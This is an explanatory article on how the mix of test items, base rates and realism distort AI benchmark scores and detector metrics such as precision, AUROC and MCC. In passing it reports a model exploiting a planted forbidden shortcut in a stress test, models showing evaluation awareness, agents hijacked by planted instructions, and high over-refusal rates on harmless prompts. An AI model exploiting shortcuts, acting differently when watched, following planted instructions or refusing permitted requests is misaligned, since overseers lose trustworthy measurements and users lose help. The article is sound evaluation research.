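# How the mix and realism of test items shape the measured accuracy and safety of AI systems

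## Why a test score depends on which items are in the test

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems judge them largely by tests. A test, or benchmark, is a set of items with a rule for marking the answers. An item may be an exam question, a programming task that would take an engineer an afternoon, or a case to classify, such as whether a message is an attack or whether a scan shows a tumour. The usual score is the share of items the system got right or, in a safety test, the share on which it behaved acceptably.

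The people who build a test may write its items, copy them from school examinations or pick them from a product's logs. Each method gives different proportions of easy and hard items, harmless and dangerous ones, and natural and contrived ones. These proportions are the item mix, and changing them usually changes the score, even if the system stays the same.

### A score is a weighted average

Suppose a test contains several kinds of item. Write *w* for the share of the test that one kind makes up, and *a* for the system's accuracy on that kind. Then

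score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

where the shares add up to 1. Take a model that solves 95% of easy items and 40% of hard ones. On a test that is 80% easy it scores 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84. A firm buys the model on the strength of that 84% and gives it work of which only 30% is easy. The average is now 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.565. The firm expected about one failure in six tasks and gets more than four in ten. Nothing about the model has changed: both accuracies are what they were, and only the weights have moved.

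A system's target population is the set of cases it will meet in use, in the proportions in which it will meet them. With two kinds of item, easy and hard, the gap between the test score and accuracy in the target population is the difference in their shares of easy items times the difference in the system's accuracy on easy and hard items. In the example above, this is 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275, or 27.5 points. The mix therefore doesn't distort the score if the test has the same proportions as the target population, or if the system is equally accurate on easy and hard items, but neither condition is common.

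Real test items vary in difficulty by degree, and Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the same identity for a continuous scale in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They place every item between 0 (easiest) and 1 (hardest), and the score is the model's success rate at each difficulty, averaged over the difficulties of the items in the test. They also define a target distribution, which is the spread of difficulty that the tester cares about. For 25 popular benchmarks, they calculated how far the items would have to move along the scale, on average, to be evenly spread. For ten of them, this distance was at least a tenth of the scale. Sun and colleagues treat the even spread as a neutral default for when nobody has stated a target, and they say an uneven test is not flawed if its unevenness fits its purpose. But many leaderboard readers mistakenly take the score as neutral.

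When a test pools cases from several sources, it is easy to check how much the scores depend on the mix. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests how well language models judge the urgency of a patient's condition. Leaving out each source of cases in turn changed individual accuracy scores by up to 13.5 percentage points, and giving the four levels of urgency equal weight lowered every model's accuracy. The paper concludes that the pooled accuracy describes the released mix of cases, not any population of patients.

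Adding more items of the same kind does not solve this problem. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes two meanings of a reported accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the specific questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions, and it is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a different figure. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the test questions while the evidence that they differ on similar questions is weak. But even generalized accuracy is not accuracy in use. In the example, a hundred thousand more questions with the same mix would estimate the 84% to within a fraction of a percentage point, but the firm would still get 56.5%.

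### Positive and negative cases

Many systems under test are detectors, which either flag a case or let it pass. A positive case is one the detector should flag, such as an attack, a fake or a disease, and all other cases are negative. The terms for scoring detectors come largely from medicine, as does the table below. *Biostatistics*, an article on reading such tables, takes its figures from Remein and Wilkerson, who tried the Folin-Wu test, a colour test for blood sugar, on 70 diabetic patients and 510 presumably healthy people.

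| | Diabetic (positive) | Healthy (negative) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the person | 56 | 49 | 105 |
| Test does not flag the person | 14 | 461 | 475 |
| Total | 70 | 510 | 580 |

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the detector flags, here 56 of 70, or 80%. Machine-learning papers usually call it recall or the true-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that the detector flags, here 49 of 510, or 9.6%. Specificity is one minus this rate, or 90.4%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, here 56 of 105, or 53%. Doctors call it positive predictive value. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that are positive, here 70 of 580, or 12%.

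Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single column of the table. Precision is calculated across a row, so it depends on how many people are in each column. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives the usual rule that sensitivity and specificity are treated as stable properties of a test, while precision changes with the prevalence of the disease. In the Folin-Wu data, the 12% reflects how many healthy and diabetic people the researchers chose to include, not how common diabetes is. This is why *Biostatistics* allows percentages only down the columns. The 53% precision also depends on that choice, and the same blood test would have a lower precision in a population where diabetes was rarer.

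Accuracy mixes the columns as well. For a detector the weighted average has just two terms, as *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* sets out:

accuracy = sensitivity × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate)

With the numbers above, this gives 0.80 × 0.12 + 0.904 × 0.88, or about 89%. In a test with as many diabetic as healthy people, the same detector would score 85%. Its accuracy falls as positive cases become more common because it classifies them correctly less often than negative ones. The accuracy of a detector with higher sensitivity than specificity would rise instead, and the base rate has no effect only when the two are equal.

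Sensitivity is an average over different kinds of positive case, some obvious and some faint, and the false-positive rate is an average over different kinds of negative case. These rates therefore carry over from one population to another only if the mix of cases among the positives and among the negatives stays the same. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 2% of ordinary messages but 30% of hard negatives, which are harmless messages that closely resemble attacks, such as a security teacher's explanation of how a break-in works. If hard negatives make up 5% of the harmless messages in a test, the filter's false-positive rate is 3.4%. If they make up half, it is 16%.

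### Three aims that call for different mixes

The right mix of items depends on whether the tester wants to rank systems, find where a system fails, or estimate how often it will fail in use.

A test item helps rank systems only if some pass it and others fail. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that items far below the level of the best systems stop telling them apart, and that items far above it may do no better, because every system fails them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report of test results published with its latest flagship model, includes an example. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, Astra scored 58.3 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 57.0. On the "Hard" version they scored 36.6 and 33.1, and on the "Consensus" version both scored 95.5. (These are marks against a grading scheme, adjusted for length.) The Hard version separates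 the two models most, and the Consensus version doesn't separate them at all. Astra's own score varies by almost 60 points across the three versions, though the choice of items doesn't explain all of that difference, because the versions also differ in what graders look for.

The wrong mix of items distorts estimates of systems' performance more often than it changes their ranking. If a batch of items is harder for all systems by about the same amount, their scores drop together and their order stays the same. *AcuityBench* reports roughly this pattern. When sources of cases were dropped, the order of the models stayed close to the original, though one exclusion moved a model by five places. The order can still reverse if systems have different strengths and the mix favours one of them.

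Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined 22 tests of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They computed a coefficient between 0 and 1 for how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between the things compared rather than from accidents of the test. The coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems (a model plus the software that connects it to its tools), but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models alone. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the models' coefficient by no more than 0.097, because the main uncertainty came from how few kinds of connecting software the tests included. A leaderboard can therefore rank complete systems very well but the models inside them poorly. Hardy and colleagues add that reliable ranking does not guarantee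 reliable absolute scores.

The makers of a stress test, by contrast, fill it with unusually difficult or adversarial cases because they want to see failures and learn from them. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began with 500 prompts that each came with a source text. One model answered, another graded from 0 to 100 how badly the answer departed from the source or from sound reasoning, and a third role, the editor, rewrote the prompt to make the next answer worse. After several rounds, the researchers kept the prompt with the worst answer. The mean grade rose from 25 to 82 for unsupported additions and from 29 to 79 for errors of reasoning, although the same model answered throughout. Lee and colleagues therefore say that their scores describe the failures they found under this search, not how common such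 failures are in ordinary use.

Their prompts were also of little help in ranking models. When they gave five models 200 of the prompts, each model got a grade of 80 or more on between 107 and 114 of them, so the totals were nearly the same. Yet one model's grade on a prompt was a poor guide to another's. The prompt-by-prompt correlations between models ranged from only 0.04 to 0.19, and the prompts that drew the worst answers differed from model to model. This pattern is more useful than the score levels, which mean little for current systems because the models were small and are now old.

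Developers warn that test scores depend on which items are included. OpenAI built one set of safety conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users had reported an error. It states that the error rates on both tests do not represent those in normal traffic. OpenAI gave a similar warning about its tests of Anthropic's Claude 4 models.

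Estimating how often a system will fail in use requires the ordinary mix of tasks, including the dull and easy ones, which tests with the other two aims avoid. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had the new and the old model redo the last step of each in a simulation. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol in 73 of them, or 0.135%. In a stress test reported in the same document, OpenAI gave that model the hardest exercises from a set on breaking into software and planted a forbidden shortcut beside each. The model mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts. The two tests measured different behaviours, so one figure cannot be divided by the other, but 55.4% would be a badly wrong estimate of the rate of misconduct in ordinary work. A stress-test result is not an upper limit on that rate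 either. The other model, Astra, never attacked the shortcut, but the monitor flagged it 34 times on the ordinary tasks.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the share of passes and failures. That share can mislead because it doesn't reflect how often each kind of request occurs in real use. They propose multiplying the failure rate in each category by how common the category is in real conversations. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 4.9% of hateful ones. Self-harm made up about 0.05% of a large collection of real conversations and hateful content 0.14%, which gives about one self-harm failure and seven hate failures per 100,000 queries. These estimates are rough and hold only if the benchmark's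 requests resemble what users type.

A single number cannot serve all three aims, as the model that solves 95% of easy items and 40% of hard items shows. A tester who ranks it against strong rivals drops the easy items, which all of them solve, and reports 40%. A stress tester who keeps only the items it failed reports something near zero. A tester who samples the firm's actual work reports 56.5%. Each figure is correct, but working out one from another requires the accuracy on each kind of item and the share of each kind, which the headline score leaves out.

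### Where a test and real use can part ways

A test can differ from its target population in the share of positive cases, the spread of difficulty, and realism. The first two affect the score by changing how much weight each kind of item gets in the average. A tester who knows the system's accuracy on each kind of item, and how common each kind is in use, can correct these weights afterwards, which is called reweighting.

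Realism affects the accuracy measured on each kind of item. The weighted average of these accuracies applies in real use only if the system does as well on each kind of item in the test as it does at work. A tidy, artificial item may lack whatever makes the real case difficult. A model may also notice that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Even in OpenAI's simulation of ordinary work, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which several models had produced. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its measured accuracy on every kind of item may be wrong, and changing the weights will not correct it.

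## How rare positive cases change what a detector's alarm means

Test makers often include about as many positive cases, such as attacks, fakes or diseased patients, as harmless ones. Positive cases are usually much rarer in use, so most of the alarms from a detector that seems excellent can be false. A tester can correct for this afterwards by reweighting the results to match the share of positive cases expected in use. The correction matters most for precision, the share of alarms that are right.

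### From the base rate to precision

Suppose a detector examines *N* cases. Write π for the base rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate. There are πN positive cases, and the detector flags a share *s* of them, which gives sπN correct alarms. The other (1 − π)N cases are negative, and it flags a share *f* of those, which gives f(1 − π)N false alarms. Precision is the number of correct alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and *N* cancels out:

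precision = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

This follows from Bayes' theorem. The table shows the calculation for a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate that examines 100,000 cases.

| Base rate | Positive cases | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% | 95% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% | 95% |
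| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% | 95% |

Accuracy stays at 95% because this detector's sensitivity and specificity are equal. Precision falls because there are fewer correct alarms as positive cases become rarer, while the number of false alarms levels off near 5,000.

This calculation is often easier with odds. The odds that an alarm is right are the odds before the alarm, π/(1 − π), multiplied by s/f, which is 19 for this detector. At a base rate of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99 and the alarm raises them to 19 to 99, or about one chance in six, so the alarm is informative even though it is probably false.

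At a 1% base rate, reducing false positives would improve this detector's precision much more than increasing its sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would raise *s*/*f* only from 19 to 20 and precision from 16% to 17%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise precision to 49%. In general, at least half of the alarms are right only if *f* is no larger than *s*π/(1 − π). A detector with 95% sensitivity therefore needs a false-positive rate below 1% when one case in a hundred is positive, and below 0.1% when one in a thousand is.

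### An old result from intrusion detection

Intrusion detection systems search a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in, and almost everything in the logs is harmless. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate limits such a system's usefulness more than the share of intrusions it catches does. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare its target is. Axelsson's opening example is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

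Axelsson then imagined a site with a few dozen users whose computers write a million log records a day. With two attempted intrusions a day and about ten records for each, 2 records in every 100,000 belong to an intrusion. A system that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms would still be right. But a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which sounds very good, would produce many more false alarms than true ones. Counting every ten records as one event, the site would get about a hundred false alarms a day and at most two true ones. Axelsson expected a security officer would soon learn to ignore them all.

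Axelsson assumed these numbers and called them subjective, so the figure of 1 in 100,000 is not a standard for other systems. The argument holds with other numbers, as long as harmless events vastly outnumber attacks.

### Detectors of hijacked AI agents

The problem has returned with AI agents. An agent that reads e-mail or web pages may find instructions that an attacker planted there and follow them, for instance by sending data to the attacker. Several research groups have built detectors that look for such hijackings in the agent's trace, the record of the tools it called and what they returned.

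Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that included both positive and negative cases, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases. None of the evaluations varied that share. Only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on one chosen threshold, and six didn't test on data from a second source. Abbasi et al. found the evaluations through targeted searches up to September 2026 and say they may have missed some. They expect successful hijackings to be a small but unknown share of the sessions a real security team would check.

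To see what such evaluations miss, the researchers tested several detectors of their own and one released by Meta. Most of the work used AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic traces from five areas, including banking and coding. Of these, 5,536 contain a successful attack, 4,000 are ordinary, 1,500 are hard negatives and 1,500 contain a failed attack. Each detector scores a trace and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. For the detectors they trained, the researchers fixed the threshold at a level that caught 80% of the attacks in the training data. They measured sensitivity and the false-positive rate on 831 attacked and 825 harmless test traces, then put both into the precision formula with base rates from 1% to 10%. In an earlier version of the study, they discarded attacks until the rest made up 2% of the test. The formula uses every attack, and the older method's interval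 for one detector's average precision at 2% was almost two and a half times as wide.

They also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), probably the most common summary of a detector's performance. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked trace scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every attacked trace above every harmless one gives 1.

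| Detector | AUROC | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% attacks | Alarms per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
| Behaviour and tools used | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Behaviour and order of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| Full text of the trace | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 233 |
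| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 324 |

The detector that uses behaviour and tools has an AUROC of 0.879, which would look respectable in most papers. But among 1,000 sessions with 20 hijackings, it catches about 15 and raises about 188 false alarms, or about twelve for every correct one. If only one session in a thousand were hijacked, its precision would be 0.4%. AlignmentCheck, the released detector, uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves what the user wanted. With its own decision rule, it does no better, although it catches more attacks.

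The perfect precision in the table is misleading because AgentDrift's generator left different wording in each category of trace, and a detector that reads the full text can learn that wording. When Abbasi and colleagues tried the detector on recorded agent runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.520 and it raised no alarms. Even on AgentDrift, where it raised no false alarms on 825 harmless traces, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, precision would be 77% with a 2% base rate, but only about 15% with a 0.1% base rate. A test for rare events therefore needs a great many harmless cases to estimate the false-positive rate precisely.

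The kind of harmless case matters as much as the base rate. The detector that uses behaviour and tools flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless traces and 38.7% of hard negatives. If 2% of traces are attacks, its precision is 0.117 when all the harmless traces are ordinary, 0.076 when 27% of them are hard negatives, as in the test, and 0.039 when all of them are hard negatives. With the test's mix of harmless traces, the base rate would have to rise from 1% to a little over 3% to raise precision from 0.039 to 0.117. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that a precision figure means little without a description of the negative cases, and they ask evaluators to report the false-positive rate separately for each kind.

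AgentDrift is synthetic, and nobody knows whether 2% is near the real rate of hijacking. The detectors are mostly the researchers' own, so the numbers don't describe the published detectors in the audit. But the study's main result depends little on the data. At a base rate of 2%, any detector with a false-positive rate of 19% will raise mostly false alarms, because even perfect sensitivity would give a precision of under 10%.

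### A tie that a lower base rate breaks

The base rate can also change which of two detectors is preferable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble that combines five scores from three detectors, including the single one. The test set had 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 synthetic faces, and both systems classified 94.7% of the images correctly. Each was right on 81 images that the other got wrong.

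The equal totals came from different errors. The ensemble caught 96.0% of the synthetic faces and wrongly flagged 6.6% of the photographs, while the single detector caught 90.1% and wrongly flagged 0.7%. On a balanced test, the ensemble's 5.9-point advantage in sensitivity offsets its 5.9-point higher false positive rate. When only 1% of images are synthetic, there are 99 photographs for every synthetic image, so a one-point rise in the false positive rate adds 99 times as many errors as a one-point drop in sensitivity. Precision is then 57% for the single detector and 13% for the ensemble.

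On one popular score the order reverses. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it is high only if both are. An appendix to *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models, writes it in a form that shows where the base rate comes in:

F1 = 2s / (2s + f(1 − π)/π + 1 − s)

The paper replaces π with a stated base rate, whatever the share of positive cases in the test, so that scores from different tests can be compared. On the balanced set of faces, the ensemble has a slightly higher F1 than the single detector, 0.948 against 0.944. At a base rate of 1%, the same error rates give an F1 of 0.23 for the ensemble and 0.69 for the single detector. Someone who chose by F1 on the balanced test would have picked the ensemble, whose alarms are far less reliable at the 1% base rate.

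These rates probably overstate how well both systems perform. Singh and colleagues discovered late that the photographs and synthetic faces had been saved with different compression settings, so a program could separate them from compression alone. The synthetic faces also come from a 2019 generator. The example's arithmetic is sound, but its rates are a poor guide to how well either system would do on current images. An operator could also raise the ensemble's threshold to reduce false alarms, though this would lose some sensitivity. That tradeoff is a reason to consider the expected base rate when choosing the threshold.

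### Authors accused of using AI

With some detectors, every false alarm accuses an innocent person. Scientific conferences have rules on how authors may use AI, and an obvious way to enforce them is to run a detector on every submission. In *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) consider a conference with 20,000 submissions and a detector that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of authors who followed the rules. They regard this as strong by current standards.

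If 5% of authors broke the rules, the detector flags 800 of the 1,000 violators and 190 of the 19,000 others, so about four in five accusations are justified. If only 1% broke the rules, it flags 160 violators and 198 innocent authors, so a flagged author is more likely innocent than guilty. The number of innocent authors flagged hardly changes, but there are far fewer violators to catch. At the same 1% violation rate, a looser threshold that wrongly flags 5% of innocent authors and still catches 80% of violators produces 990 false accusations and 160 correct ones, so about six in seven flagged authors are innocent.

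The conference doesn't know which of these situations it is in, because nobody can observe the violation rate directly. It also can't assume that the share of papers flagged equals the violation rate. In the second situation, the detector flags 358 papers, or 1.8%, when the true rate is 1%. Methods do exist for correcting such a count for the detector's errors.

Hard negatives, which are permitted items that resemble violations, add to the false alarms. Many conferences allow authors to polish their English with a language model, and the polished text resembles text that a model wrote. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia note that a detector may separate fully machine-written reviews from handwritten ones very well on average and still flag permitted editing far too often. They want the conference to decide in advance what share of compliant people it is prepared to accuse, and then to ask how many violations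 a detector catches at that rate. This order makes sense wherever a false alarm harms someone. But the share of accusations that are correct still depends on the violation rate, so a flag alone can't justify a penalty.

### What AUROC leaves out

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to loose. Neither rate depends on the base rate, so the area under the curve is the same, apart from sampling error, whether attacks make up 2% or 50% of the test.

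A measure that doesn't depend on a threshold is useful for comparing detectors when nobody has settled on one. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) give this reason for their choice of main measure in *REALIS*, a large benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images. Their standard test set has 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images. They also report false-positive rates, and found that detectors did much worse on images that had been compressed, resized or otherwise processed, mainly because the detectors flagged more real images. That kind of error would most affect a platform where few of the images are AI-generated.

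The area under the ROC curve includes performance at thresholds that nobody would use. At a base rate of 2%, a detector that catches 80% of attacks needs a false-positive rate of at most 1.6% for half of its alarms to be right. Only the leftmost sixtieth of the plot meets that condition, and nearly all of the area comes from the rest.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how many attacks they catch and how often their alarms are right. Suppose one detector recognises 30% of attacks with certainty and scores everything else at random, which gives an AUROC of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65. Another scores attacks slightly higher than harmless cases on average, with the scores in each group following a bell curve, and its AUROC is also 0.65. If 1% of cases are attacks, the first detector can use a strict threshold at which it catches 30% of attacks and every alarm is right. With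 a threshold that flags 1% of harmless cases, the second catches fewer than 4% of attacks, and fewer than 4% of its alarms are right.

Similarly, AlignmentCheck's AUROC on AgentDojo was almost the same with Llama as the underlying model (0.930) as with Claude (0.934), but its released decision rule flagged 17.3% of harmless runs with Llama and 3.8% with Claude. At a base rate of 2%, its precision would therefore be 0.096 with Llama and 0.320 with Claude. The Claude figure is uncertain, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.59, because the benchmark has only 392 harmless runs. On AgentDrift, however, Claude gave more false alarms than Llama.

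### Precision-recall curves and a fixed base rate

A precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity (recall), so it shows what share of alarms are false at each level of sensitivity. The usual summary is the area under the curve (AUPRC) or a closely related measure called average precision.

The area under a precision-recall curve depends on the test's share of positive cases. A detector that guesses gets an area roughly equal to that share, so 0.5 is no better than guessing on a balanced test but far better on a test with 2% attacks, where guessing gets about 0.02. Areas from tests with different shares are therefore not comparable. A curve from a balanced test is also as misleading as any other score about how reliable alarms will be in use.

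As a remedy, Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, proposed calculating precision at every threshold from the formula, using a reference base rate chosen by the tester in place of the test's own. Calibrated average precision is the average of these values, each weighted by the sensitivity gained at that threshold. For the agent detector with an AUROC of 0.879, it is 0.523 at a reference base rate of 10%, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%.

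Calibrated average precision can also rank detectors differently from AUROC. On AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck with Llama has a higher AUROC than the detector that reads only general behaviour (0.856 against 0.830), but a lower calibrated average precision at a 2% base rate (0.089 against 0.152). At the thresholds the two detectors used, AlignmentCheck was slightly ahead again, with a precision of 0.073 against 0.054. Calibrated average precision reflects how a detector ranks cases at a stated base rate. It can't replace the precision at the threshold that someone will set, and it would also change with a different mix of hard negatives.

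### The dispute over rare classes

Many researchers favor precision-recall measures when positive cases are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argued for precision-recall plots in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. When there are many negative cases, even a detector with high specificity raises many false alarms, but people who see a steep ROC curve and high specificity conclude that the detector is reliable. A precision-recall plot prevents that mistake.

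McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, object to a stronger claim, that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better number for comparing models whenever positives are rare. They wrote both areas in the same terms. Let *t* run over the scores of the positive cases, let f(t) be the false-positive rate with the threshold at *t*, and let q(t) be the share of all cases that score above *t*. Then

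AUROC = 1 − average of f(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of f(t)/q(t)

π is the same for all models tested on the same data, so the difference comes from dividing by q(t). When the threshold *t* is high, few cases score above it, so q(t) is small and a false positive carries a large penalty, whereas AUROC counts false positives equally at all thresholds.

A list of five cases shows the effect. Ordered from highest score to lowest, they are negative, positive, negative, negative, positive. The AUROC is 2/6, because the positive case ranks higher in two of the six positive-negative pairs, and the average precision is (1/2 + 2/5)/2 = 0.45. Swapping the first and second cases corrects one mistake, raising the AUROC to 3/6 and the average precision to 0.70. Swapping the fourth and fifth instead also raises the AUROC to 3/6, but raises the average precision only to 0.50.

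McDermott and colleagues therefore argue that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare positive cases are. A laboratory that can afford to synthesise only the most promising drug molecules cares about the top of the ranking, so AUPRC suits it. In cancer screening, a missed case is the worst error, so mistakes near the bottom of the ranking matter most, and AUPRC gives them the least weight. They also show that AUPRC can favour groups in which positive cases are more common. In a simulation with base rates of 5% in one group and 1% in another, choosing changes according to AUPRC improved the ranking in the first group and, in the more realistic version, worsened it in the second. Results were mixed on real data sets, where the groups' base rates were closer together.

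A search for the claim's origin covered over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Saito and Rehmsmeier ask what a reader of a plot will believe about a detector's reliability, while McDermott and colleagues ask which single number people should use to choose between models. McDermott and colleagues accept that a high AUROC can mislead a reader about rare cases, but they don't think its absolute value matters when comparing models. When an agent monitor's alarms go to a few busy analysts, false alarms at high scores do the most harm, and by McDermott and colleagues' own test this favors a precision-based measure. They prefer AUROC for a screening test, but AUROC gives mistakes at low scores only the same weight as mistakes at high scores,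 so it is the less bad of the two areas under the curve and still not a good fit. Once someone knows how a detector will be used, its sensitivity and false-positive rate at the intended threshold, with precision at a few plausible base rates, are more informative than either area.

### When the error rates move too

These calculations all assume that sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same when the base rate changes. This requires that the mix of attacks and the mix of harmless cases each stay the same. Under that assumption, a tester can measure both rates on a balanced set, which takes few resources, and then calculate precision for any base rate. Abbasi and colleagues state this assumption explicitly.

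If only the proportion of attacks changes, we can reasonably assume that software with a fixed threshold will keep the same detection and false-alarm rates, because it scores each trace on its own, regardless of how many attacks came before. Human examiners, however, tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

But moving from a test to real use seldom changes only the proportions. The harmless cases in use may include more or fewer hard negatives than the test did. In the agent study, Abbasi and colleagues also simulated tools that the detector had never met in training, by hiding the names of a growing share of the tools. The detector that follows the order of tool calls wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless traces with all names visible and 73.7% with none visible. At the higher rate, even perfect sensitivity would give a precision of less than 3% at a base rate of 2%, compared with the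 24% calculated from the original rates. Hiding every name is an extreme case, and a change in training removed most of the damage. Still, a company that installs such a detector will have tools of its own, and Abbasi and colleagues advise checking the threshold on the company's own traffic before trusting the alarms.

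## Tests that contain mostly one kind of case

A test must include harmless cases to measure how often a detector raises false alarms, but some tests include few or none. When nearly all the items share one correct response, a program that always gives that response scores well.

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors of AI-generated or manipulated images: five commercial services, seven general-purpose models that accept images, and 24 open-source programs. Of the 100 test images, 79 were fake and 21 were real, so a program that labels every image "fake" would be right 79% of the time. Only three detectors did better. One of them, an open-source program called dima806, flagged all the fakes as fake, but also 19 of the 21 real photographs.

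GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, classified 71% of the images correctly. It flagged 71 of the fakes and every real photograph, so its specificity was zero. The table compares it with other detectors and with always answering "fake" or always answering "real". The column for 1% fakes is calculated from each detector's error rates.

| Detector | Fakes flagged | Real images flagged | Accuracy in the test | Accuracy with 1% fakes |
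|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "fake" | 79 of 79 | 21 of 21 | 79% | 1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71 of 79 | 21 of 21 | 71% | 0.9% |
| dima806 | 79 of 79 | 19 of 21 | 81% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 49% | 99.4% |
| Neural Defend | 77 of 78 | 3 of 21 | 96% | 86% |
| Always "real" | 0 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 21% | 99% |

GLM-5.2's accuracy on the test was 22 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8's, yet it couldn't tell fake images from real photographs at all. Its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, while Opus reached 0.79 and never labeled a real photograph as fake. Accuracy is also a poor guide when only 1% of the images are fake, because a model can score 99% by always answering "real".

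Deshmukh and colleagues expected this, and ranked the detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead. Write TP and FN for the fakes that a detector flags and misses, and TN and FP for the real images that it passes and flags. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1. A detector that gives every item the same answer gets 0 by convention, whatever the mix of cases, so the coefficient exposes it. For GLM-5.2 the numerator is 71 × 0 − 21 × 8 = −168, which gives an MCC of −0.15. The MCC of a detector that does discriminate still depends on the mix, so values from tests with different mixes aren't comparable. Opus scored 0.32, but the same error rates on a balanced test would give 0.46.

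With only 21 real photographs, Opus's clean record is compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as about 13%.

### Safety tests with only harmful requests

Many safety tests include requests that a language model should refuse. If a test contains only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Adding harmless requests, especially ones that sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a frozen program?", makes it possible to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses.

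Researchers have been adding such cases for several years. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) traces this work from XSTest and OKTest, two collections of safe prompts that look risky, to the much larger OR-Bench. According to *SafeSearch* (2025), a paper on training search agents, the original OR-Bench study reported refusal rates above 90% for Anthropic's Claude 3 models and above 40% for Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 series. Those models are now old, and the prompts are hard negatives, so the results don't show how often the models refused requests in ordinary conversation.

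A test made only of harmless prompts has the opposite fault, because a model that complies with everything passes it. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) therefore uses 580 prompts, of which 340 are safe and 240 are unsafe. It derives some of the unsafe prompts from safe ones by removing the detail that made them safe. A model would score only 41% on this set by refusing everything and 59% by complying with everything.

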